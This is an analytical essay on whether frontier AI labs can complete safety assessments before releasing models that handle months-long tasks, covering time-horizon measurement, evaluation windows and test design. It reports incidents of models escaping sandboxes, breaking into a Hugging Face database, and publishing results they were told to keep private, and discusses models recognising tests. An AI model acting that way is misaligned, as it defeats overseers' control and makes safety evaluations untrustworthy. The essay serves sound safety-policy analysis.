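# Release cadence and task horizon: can AI labs finish safety assessments before releasing models that carry out months-long tasks?

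## The question and the argument behind it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The companies that build them, known as labs, test each new model before releasing it, because a capable enough model could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon, or could take harmful actions that nobody asked for. Testing takes time, which is getting scarcer as models become able to carry out longer tasks and labs release new ones every few weeks or months.

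Suppose an AI lab has built a model to do software projects that would each take a skilled engineer three months. The lab released its last model six weeks ago and wants to release this one in two weeks. Before then, its staff, and perhaps some outside testers, have to decide whether the model is safe to release. Can they learn enough in two weeks about how it behaves on a three-month project?

The release interval in this example (the time between one release by a developer and its next) is plausible. Within ten days in November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and Google released three Gemini 4 models, having released another a month earlier. There was somewhat less to test than the number of names suggests, because Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model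 as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Laboratories also hold some models back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its newer safety requirements slow its releases.

The "three months" refers to human working time. Researchers describe a model's capability by its time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long a skilled human would take. David Rein, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, stresses in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that the length is the time people need. The model's running time, meaning the clock time it spends on the task, can be far shorter, so testing a model on a three-month task need not take three months.

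### From training to release

During training, developers save versions of a model at intervals, called checkpoints, which they can start testing long before the model is finished. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body of the large developers, describes quick comparisons with earlier models as an early warning of jumps in ability. But an early checkpoint may do badly on a test only because it hasn't yet had the later training that makes its abilities usable.

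OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages, research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next. During research, the model runs in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments without live internet access. In internal deployment, the developer's own staff and systems use the model for real work, before or without public release. Citing the same OpenAI document, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that employees at this stage can connect the model to more of the internet, to the company's Slack and code repositories, and to internal infrastructure.

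A model can therefore do damage before anyone outside the company has used it. OpenAI reported two cases within a week in July 2026, which the news site Transformer describes in *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. In one, models taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and data. In the other, an unreleased model got onto the internet and published benchmark results that OpenAI had told it to keep private.

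Once there is a candidate for release, the developer's own teams run their main tests, and outside testers may get access for a limited period, the evaluation window. Testers told Axios, in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they share a single connection to the model with other testers and are cut off when they reach a usage cap. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of tests, fixes and more tests before the release decision. Every fix changes the model, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that a model may change so much in the last 20 business days before release that outside testers' results apply to a different version from the one released.

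The developer publishes evaluation results in a system card, a report released with the model that often gives little detail on how the testers reached those results. The company decides whether to release the model under its safety framework, a published policy that sets out in advance which abilities would be too dangerous without safeguards. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google's is the Frontier Safety Framework. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

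Astra is a recent example of how a test result affects such a decision. In August 2026, OpenAI said that preliminary tests could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, the highest in its framework (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). After more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, that the model had reached that level because, with the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could still release Astra after this finding, but it needed stronger safeguards first. By then, OpenAI had also announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

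A developer can release a model in stages, first to a few selected users and then to larger groups, with the option to stop or withdraw it at each step. This is called staged access. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers who open a model to trusted partners, or to users under tight usage limits, while they are still testing it. In such cases, it can be unclear whether an assessment was finished "before release".

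### Who does the testing

Most testing happens inside the companies, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* points out. Outside the companies, METR measures how long a task a model can complete alone and examines how well developers monitor their models. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions, and SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests models' abilities in biology. The UK AI Security Institute, a state body, examines frontier models for serious risks such as cyberattacks and biological misuse. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce, tests models mainly for risks to national security.

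The private testers depend on the companies for access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that short testing windows and limited access are "downstream of this problem". A tester who relies on a company's goodwill is in a poor position to demand another month. Some companies have begun to offer embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside the developer with nearly the same access as employees. OpenAI announced its first group of these evaluators on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems when their work requires it.

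### What the testers have to find out

A safety and security assessment of a frontier model covers the model's dangerous capabilities, its behavior, the strength of the safeguards around it, and its containment.

Tests for dangerous abilities check whether a model could seriously help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out advanced cyberattacks, or automate AI research. The hard part is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, supporting software or further training. When a model fails a test, either it lacks the ability or the testers haven't found the setup that brings it out, and a hurried tester can't easily tell which. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation among the commitments that company frameworks share.

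Safety assessment is also less developed for tasks that involve months of work. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as areas with mature tests, but places "long-range autonomy" among the areas where the company was still working out what the threats were and how to test for them.

Conduct is what a model does with its abilities when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. It covers whether the model stays within its instructions, cheats, or hides what it is doing. Researchers usually discuss this as alignment. Testers study conduct by watching runs. A run is one attempt at a task from start to end, and its trajectory is the full sequence of the system's reasoning, actions and results. Conduct is probably the hardest of the four objects to test, because models increasingly recognise when they are in a test. Alex Mallen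 of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative beyond the particular settings that produced them. He still thinks such tests have some value, and that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal.

Safeguards prevent people from misusing a model's dangerous abilities or stop a bad action midway. They include the model's trained refusals and automatic monitoring of its work. Testers attack safeguards with role-play, misleading instructions and persistent questioning, a practice called red-teaming. Containment keeps the model itself inside the systems it is permitted to use. OpenAI tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, break out of their security boundaries, or contact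 other AI agents they have been isolated from. Containment failed on 20 September 2026, when a model in training got limited internet access through a misconfigured network service. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

Published estimates of how long an assessment takes tend to cover only part of this. The Frontier Model Forum estimates a few days to a couple of weeks for the more common methods, but its report covers dangerous abilities and explicitly excludes new safeguards and alignment. A safety case would be more complete. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls them something to build towards and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for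 AI.

### The argument in five premises

The case that laboratories can't keep up goes as follows.

1. People will give models tasks worth months of human work.
2. An adequate assessment must cover a model's conduct over runs as long as those in use.
3. Such an assessment takes longer than the time available before release.
4. Testers cannot shorten it enough to make it fit.
5. Checks made earlier or later cannot stand in for it.

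Therefore laboratories cannot finish adequate safety assessments before they release models that carry out months-long tasks.

The conclusion follows if all five premises are true. All five are disputed, and critics who reject different premises will favor different measures. Someone who thinks premise 4 is false will want better test methods, while someone who thinks premise 5 is false will put the money into monitoring and staged access.

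Premise 1 is a forecast. Time horizons have grown fast, and *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* extends the recent trend to reach one-month software tasks (167 working hours) by the end of 2027, though the post itself calls this extrapolation irresponsible. Rein told AXRP that the measured tasks took from a few seconds to eight or ten hours. A month of self-contained programming also may not resemble a month of an employee's ordinary work, which draws on the employee's background knowledge.

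Premise 2 concerns whether results from short tests carry over to long runs. *Emergence World* (2026), which presents a platform for watching groups of AI agents over weeks to months, argues that they can't until someone has measured how much conduct differs between long and short runs. OpenAI similarly said in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that tests are most useful when they match the length of real runs. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) gives a reason to think short tests may be more informative than this suggests. Models do worse on longer tasks, but part of that decline may be ordinary compounding of errors. A model that gets each of 100 independent stages right 99% of the time will finish without a mistake in about 37% of runs (0.99 to the power of 100), even though its reliability at each stage stays the same. Testers could then predict success on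 the long run from results on the short stages. However, this reasoning is about success at the task, and it doesn't show whether misconduct adds up in the same way.

Whether premise 3 holds depends partly on the release dates that laboratories choose. NPR reports that SecureBio had four business days with Astra, but 20 are often necessary according to a standard that several testing organisations have adopted. A laboratory could move its release date to allow more time, so the "cannot" in the argument strictly means "cannot at the present pace".

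The simplest argument for premise 4 is that long runs allow too many sequences of actions to test them all. If an AI system can choose among ten actions at each step, twenty steps allow 10²⁰ sequences. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, calls exhaustive testing of long runs intractable for this reason. It also lists substitutes, including stress tests on selected chains of dangerous actions and tests built from past incidents. Nobody tests aircraft exhaustively either, so a defender of premise 4 has to show that the substitutes leave out something an adequate assessment needs.

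The dispute over premise 5 is about what developers can learn outside the evaluation window. In the case OpenAI described in July, an internal model built for very long runs misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. Staff noticed because only a limited group was using the model, under monitoring. They paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and later restored limited use. OpenAI concludes that developers need monitored use as well as testing, since no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything. A supporter of premise 5 could answer that this works only when the early failures are mild. The Frontier Model Forum itself notes that being able to reverse a deployment helps mainly with risks that build up gradually, and much less with sudden, severe harm.

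Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that release is the wrong deadline. In a post quoted by Axios, he wrote that release is "just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable model with bad aims would already do damage during training or internal tests. If he is right, even a lab that finished every test the day before release would be too late to prevent that damage.

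## What a months-long task is: human working time, running time and cost

Premise 1 holds that people will give models tasks worth months of human work. For an employee, three months of work takes three months and costs three months' pay, so nobody has to say which of these they mean by "a three-month task". With an AI system, the time a skilled person would need, the clock time the system spends and the size of the bill can all be very different. (Developers usually charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes.)

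### How METR measures human working time

Most claims about week-long or month-long tasks go back to a method from Kwa, West and colleagues' (2025) *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest is identifying which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. One of the longer ones is making a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster by rewriting parts of it for graphics chips, which takes eight hours.

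Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, then did the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that one very slow attempt distorts less than it would the ordinary mean. For 21 tasks the researchers had no usable human times and estimated them. Next they ran each model about eight times on each task and counted every run as a success or a failure. Finally they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

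p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ converts any number into a probability. β and h are fitted for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which the same curve crosses 80%.

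For a model with h = 16 hours and β = 0.86, using natural logarithms, the formula gives a 92% chance of success on a one-hour task, 80% on a 3.2-hour task, 50% on a 16-hour task and 23% on a 64-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore five times shorter than its 50% horizon, which is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

These percentages are averages over many tasks. METR's page of current figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks close to that length (90 minutes to three hours), GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning a failed task will therefore help only in some cases.

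METR measures the time taken by paid testers who had never seen the project before, so it compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to make some repairs to METR's own code base. That ratio may well not hold for large projects. If it did, a task of 500 hours on METR's scale (about three working months) would take an insider between 28 and 100 hours.

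METR also doesn't count a collection of independent short tasks as one long task. Solving a thousand one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand workers could each solve one. A task is long in METR's sense when its parts depend on each other, as in debugging a complex system where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Premise 2 is about this kind of task, because a system's early choices can affect what it does much later.

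### How long the system itself runs

METR writes that AI agents (models with tools that let them act over many steps) are "typically several times faster than humans" on the tasks they complete. They take fewer actions, often writing a program in one go where a person would revise it repeatedly, and they have less to look up. METR gives no exact ratio because speed varies greatly with the company hosting the model and the software around it. Nobody seems to have published a ratio for tasks that take people weeks or months, so it is uncertain how long a model would need to do three months of human work.

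A person takes three months to work 500 hours because people sleep and take weekends off. A system that worked at human speed without stopping would need 21 days. At three times human speed it would need a week, and at ten times about two days. At either of these faster speeds, a laboratory with a two-week evaluation window could complete a three-month task, and could run many copies in parallel.

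The speed-up may be smaller on very long tasks. METR's remark covers successful runs on tasks of hours, while a failing system may keep running until it hits its time limit. Some work also proceeds at a fixed pace however fast the model writes. For example, chip speed limits how quickly another model can be trained, and some projects have to wait for a colleague's approval.

Some runs already last a long time. In its July account of a model built for very long runs, OpenAI wrote that such a model's actions may unfold "over hours, days, or even weeks". Two weeks without a pause is 336 hours, about as many as a person works in two months. But a system that runs for that long hasn't necessarily done two months' worth of work, since it may have spent much of the time on dead ends.

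*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, November 2026) has much better data on running time. It gave 14 models 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or making database software faster, with limits of 4 to 18 hours of running time. It reports no human times, so it can't supply the missing ratio, but it does show that running time is partly a setting the user chooses. Six models repeated the tasks with limits as short as 1/128 of the full time, and all six scored higher with more time.

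The ranking also changed with the time limit, with GPT-6 Astra doing better at short limits and Claude Fable 5.2 at the longest. The Claude models usually stopped on their own after using about the same share of whatever limit they had. A tester who sets a shorter limit than customers will use may therefore see noticeably different behavior, even when the model never runs out of time.

Cost varies much more than running time. Under the same limits, an average attempt with Fable 5.2 used 211 million tokens and cost $105. The average cost was $235 with Astra and $1.37 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored far lower. The time limit averaged just under ten hours, of which Fable used 86% and Astra 95%, so an hour of running time cost roughly $12 with Fable and $25 with Astra. A model working at five times human speed would do 500 hours of human work in 100 hours, which would cost about $1,200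 to $2,500 if those rates held. That is little money for a company that trains frontier models, although a test programme needs many runs.

A large bill or a large total of running hours can come from many short tasks. OpenAI counts an "agent workday" as eight hours of continuous work by an agent. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents went from 0.5 to 5.7 such workdays per researcher per day, or about 46 hours of machine work. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16. Much of the total is therefore probably shorter jobs running in parallel, which METR would not count as a long task.

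### When the horizon reaches one month and three months

In Kwa and colleagues' data, the 50% horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, which cut the doubling time for models since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 was about 196 days. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of about four months for METR's earlier chart, which is between the since-2024 and since-2019 figures.

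The time until models reach a given task length can be projected by multiplying the number of doublings needed by the doubling time. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target length to the current horizon. The usual starting point is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026, estimating its time horizon at 16 hours or more. A working month is about 167 hours, so starting from 16 hours, one month is log₂(167/16) = 3.4 doublings away, and three months, or about 500 hours, is log₂(500/16) = 5.0 doublings away.

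The 80% horizon starts much lower. One figure for Mythos Preview is 3 hours and 6 minutes, which fits the usual factor of about five, though Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts it at 4 hours. From the lower figure, one month is 5.8 doublings away and three months 7.3. Counting from mid-March 2026 gives these dates:

| Doubling time | One month, 50% success | Three months, 50% | One month, 80% success | Three months, 80% |
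| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 89 days | January 2027 | end of May 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | November 2027 | February 2028 | August 2028 |
| 196 days | January 2028 | November 2028 | April 2029 | February 2030 |

The 16-hour starting value is uncertain because it was a lower bound at the edge of METR's task suite, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. However, the dates depend far more on the choice of trend than on the starting value. If the true horizon was 32 hours, every date for 50% success moves earlier by one doubling time. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, about a third of a doubling, or five or six weeks at the four-month rate. By comparison, changing the doubling time from 89 days to 196 delays the three-month task at 50% success by almost a year and a half.

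METR published its latest evaluations of public models on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than those in the original suite. According to the news site The Information, as cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), METR found that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

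If a work week is 40 hours and the count starts at Astra's release in September 2026, one-month tasks are 2.1 doublings away and three-month tasks are 3.6 doublings away. That puts them in April 2027 and October 2027, close to the dates in the four-month row of the table. The agreement suggests the arithmetic is right, but both projections depend on METR's choice of tasks.

A rougher check starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on this index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. According to iXBT, the index has been rising by 14 points a year on Epoch's estimate, while OpenAI's internal version gives 16.4. Dividing by five gives 2.8 to 3.3 doublings a year, or one every 3.7 to 4.3 months. (The rule was fitted to METR's own horizons, so this mainly tests whether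 the pace has kept up since.)

People can assign a months-long task before these dates. Suppose Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours and success falls off as steeply as in the earlier example. The formula then gives it a 23% chance of completing a one-month task and a 10% chance of completing a three-month one. Nobody has measured success rates on tasks that long, and they may well differ from the formula. Still, a customer who can easily check the result might think a one-in-ten chance of getting three months' work done is worth the price of a run. The system's conduct during failed runs matters as much for safety as its conduct during successful ones, so premise 1 could come true well before any model is good at such tasks.

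### Does the measured trend describe real work?

The tasks that METR can score automatically are cleaner than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as an environment that changes while the system works in it, and found that among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. No model in the original study reached a 30% success rate on the messier half of the tasks that take a person a minute or more, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that this should have been the headline result.

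Messiness is a fair objection to the estimated level of the horizon. It weakens the projection much less, because Kwa and colleagues found that performance was improving at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks. If that continues, messiness delays the point at which models can do month-long tasks by a few doublings of the horizon.

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents completed real research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. On these figures, the 50% horizon for research at OpenAI was around two hours in October, when Astra's horizon on METR's tasks was a work week.

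Naam takes this gap as proof that the famous charts mislead. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for cases where researchers gave agents ambiguous or impossible tasks or the agents' tools broke. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts.

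A simple calculation suggests that Naam is right about the 80% horizon, but that the 50% horizon grew much faster. It treats OpenAI's two groups of tasks as single tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints) and fits a METR-style curve through both points. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. The curve became flatter because the agents got much better at the longer tasks but remained unreliable at short ones.

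Two points per month are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% values lie outside the range of the data. According to iXBT, OpenAI also cautions that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. Still, the rough fit shows how two people could draw opposite conclusions from the same records if one looked at 50% success and the other at 80%.

Part of the gap between 40 hours and 2.2 hours probably arises because OpenAI's researchers know their own code, while METR's testers were new to the task. The gap is a factor of 18, the top of the range of 5 to 18 that Kwa and colleagues found between contractors and maintainers. Familiarity could therefore explain the whole gap only if its effect were as large as the largest they found, so messiness probably explains some of it too. If the 50% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks keeps doubling every five months, it will reach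 one month of an insider's work around May 2029 and three months around the start of 2030. These are at least two years later than the dates based on Astra's score on METR's tasks.

Work that depends on judgment looks even harder for models. METR's November update included a task in which models designed new tests of AI systems. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, and that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch tried six models on its own staff's work and none met the standard it expects of an employee. A three-month project usually requires many judgments, such as what to try next and when to give up on an approach. The evidence for premise 1 is strongest for long software tasks with a clear test of success.

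The discussion around Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* includes the point that a system with a 50% success rate is very useful to a researcher who checks each result and throws away the bad ones, but disastrous for a company that sends the output straight to customers. Unsupervised commercial use needs a success rate somewhere between 95% and 99.9%.

In the example with a 16-hour horizon, the curve reaches 95% success only for tasks of about half an hour or less. That figure is uncertain, because Kwa and colleagues say they cannot confidently measure horizons at such high success rates. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken ones could spoil the result. Companies may therefore supervise months-long runs closely for some time, which would help with safety as long as the supervisors can follow what the system is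 doing.

### Whether the trend will hold

An extrapolation from 2025 already looks too slow for the kind of task METR uses. Kwa and colleagues expected horizons to pass one month between mid-2028 and mid-2031 if the trend continued. A forecast in the newsletter Understanding AI gave 2028 for month-long tasks, assuming that horizons double every six or seven months. Astra's result implies 2027 unless growth slows.

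Some people now expect growth to speed up, because AI systems are helping to build their successors. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It also reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, an estimate that is also very uncertain. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but said it wasn't confident of that either.

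Tom Davidson wrote in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that the assessment moved him strongly towards expecting AI to automate AI research soon. It changed his view less on whether progress would then keep accelerating, since a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold it back. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, went further and now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, in which AI rapidly improves itself, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

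Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. A sceptic of the intelligence explosion, quoted in Mother Jones, wrote that the report "is missing too much". Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. According to Infobae, METR also warns that the index behind its estimate covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

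The time horizons of public models show no such jump so far. Their doubling time of 3.6 months is only slightly shorter than the earlier four months. The assessment of Anthropic included models the company had not yet released, so an acceleration at Anthropic might take a while to appear in METR's public chart.

Growth could also slow down. *METR Time Horizons*, a post that put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, also describes a scenario in which horizons go back to doubling every seven months by the end of 2026. According to the post, the faster trend may be an artefact of METR's focus on coding, which laboratories have worked on especially hard. Even with a seven-month doubling time, starting from Astra's 40 hours, models would be able to complete self-contained software tasks worth three months of work, at 50% success, by about October 2028.

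## What an adequate assessment consists of, and how long each part takes

Premise 3 is that an adequate assessment takes longer than the time available before release. Whether that is true depends on what "adequate" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

An "adequate" assessment sometimes means that the laboratory followed a set procedure by running the tests in its safety framework, letting in outside testers and publishing the results. It can also mean that the evidence shows the risk is below a stated level, for instance that a model does something seriously harmful in fewer than one run in a hundred. A third meaning is that a bad result could still change the release decision, which requires the results to arrive while the company is able and willing to act on them.

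Suppose a laboratory has two weeks to assess a model for three-month projects. Its framework requires a fixed list of tests and an outside review. Staff run every test, the longest of which would take a person 16 hours, and the model passes nearly all of them. The outside tester uses the full two weeks and submits a report on the last evening, when customers already know the launch date. The laboratory has followed its procedure exactly, but the results don't establish an upper limit on what the model can do, because it passed nearly every test. Nobody has observed it on anything like a three-month project, and an alarming report would have come too late to affect the launch.

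Weak evidence can also change a decision. OpenAI's preliminary tests of Astra in August 2026 could not rule out a critical level of cyber ability. This result set no bound on the model's ability, but OpenAI still locked it down.

If an assessment only has to follow a procedure to be adequate, premise 3 is false, because a laboratory can write a procedure that fits whatever time is available. If a bad result has to be able to change the release decision, the premise depends mostly on whether the company would delay the release. The premise is most plausible if the assessment has to bound the risk.

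Testers can calculate how many runs they need to show that a model rarely misbehaves. If it misbehaves in a fraction p of its runs, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, that chance drops below 5% at 299 runs, so if 299 runs are all clean, testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is under 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is under one in a thousand, they need 2,995 runs, all clean.

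A run on a three-month task costs roughly $1,200 to $2,500 at current prices, so the 1% bound would cost about $360,000 to $750,000 and the stricter one $3.6 million to $7.5 million. A frontier laboratory can afford either. The harder problem is that the calculation holds only if the test runs resemble real use, the model doesn't behave better when it recognises a test, and the testers notice every bad action. A 1% bound is also not very reassuring for a popular product, since 10,000 customer runs could still include nearly a hundred bad ones.

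### Choosing the harms and building the tests

An assessment starts with threat modelling, which means deciding which harms to test for. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers usually work with experts in the field to identify how a harm could come about and which steps a model might make easier. Developers keep revising their threat models, so the work has no fixed length, but most of it can happen before the model is ready. For example, the steps of a biological attack don't depend on which model is coming out next. More work remains for long autonomous tasks, since OpenAI was still working out what the threats were in 2025.

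How long testing takes depends on the harm being tested for and how capable the model is. The quickest method is to compare the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer already considers safe. This usually works for models behind the frontier, but a model with the longest time horizon so far has no equally capable predecessor to compare it with.

Developers can then test for a bottleneck, an ability without which the harm would be hard to cause, such as the laboratory skills for making a pathogen. If the model can supply that too, they may simulate the threat by having novices attempt a harmless version of the task, some with the model and some without it, and comparing how many in each group succeed. A recent study of this kind on biological weapons took months. The most capable models are therefore the most likely to need the slowest methods.

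Next, someone has to build the tasks and, if the results are to be stated as a time horizon, time people on them. In early 2026, Lawrence Chan, then at METR, estimated that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Designing the tasks would cost extra.

The same plan for three-month tasks of 500 hours would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of one person's work, and cost about $16 million at the same hourly rate. Even with 100 specialists working at once, it would take three months, because each task takes one person that long. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons would grow by nearly 80% in that time.

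A laboratory can do all of this before a particular model exists and reuse the tasks for later models. Some parts of the assessment don't require knowing how long a person would take to do the tasks. To find out whether a system hides its mistakes or goes outside the systems it is allowed to use during a long project, testers need a realistic project, but it hardly matters whether a person would need two months for it or four.

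### The shortage of hard tests

Long tasks have accumulated slowly in METR's suite. The version it adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks, only 5 of which take humans 16 hours or more. Only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more have measured human times, so the upper end of the scale depends on a few tasks whose lengths are mostly estimates.

When a model passes nearly every task, the few failures hardly constrain where METR's fitted curve crosses 50%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on more than 80% of the tasks. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval extended to 60 hours, so the result doesn't settle whether the model could do a week's work. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR arrived at three incompatible values in June 2026 and didn't consider its figures robust. A lab can't derive an upper limit on a model's horizon from such a measurement,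 and more days of testing wouldn't help much if the suite has no harder tasks.

METR added much longer tasks to its suite in November 2026, ten months after the previous version. With a doubling time of four months, task horizons grow almost sixfold in ten months. A suite that is more than hard enough at release can therefore become too easy well before the next version is ready.

Chan thinks tests that can rule out an ability are running short everywhere. Companies justify releases partly by arguing that a model is below some dangerous level of ability, and a test supports that argument only if the model fails it. In early 2025, testers could still point to benchmarks that no model passed. A year later, Opus 4.6 had maxed out the tests that Anthropic had used to show that earlier models were below the next level in its framework. To decide whether Opus 4.6 was below that level, Anthropic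 asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and they said no.

The researchers may well have been right, since they used the model every day. But as Chan points out, outsiders have reason to distrust a developer's opinion survey of its own employees. Such a survey also lacks the error bars a benchmark would have. Chan expected that by mid-2027, if progress continued at the same rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous abilities.

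He found problems with each alternative. Studies of how much a model helps people take too long to inform decisions about the newest models. Forecasters may not know the subject well enough. Outside reviewers with privileged access to company information could do better, but such arrangements were still new, and the public would have to trust the reviewers.

I think Chan's last point matters most for premise 3. All of these methods depend on the model not having the dangerous ability. If it does have the ability, a correct test will find it, and further testing can't rule it out. Assessors then have to show that the safeguards and containment are strong enough, which is a different job from measuring what the model can do.

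### Testing the model itself

Elicitation comes next, and it requires the model or at least a late checkpoint. Under the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which is for developers of general-purpose AI, testers should be at least as good at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model. They should also give the model supporting software and tools like those it will have in use. Testers can prepare much of that software on an earlier model and adjust it when the new one arrives. If customers will use the model on three-month projects, the software would have to let it keep track of its work for that long.

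Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025) that developers should also train versions of a model to be as good as possible at a dangerous task, such as designing a new bioweapon, and test those versions. Only OpenAI had committed to this, and he found limited evidence that it was following through.

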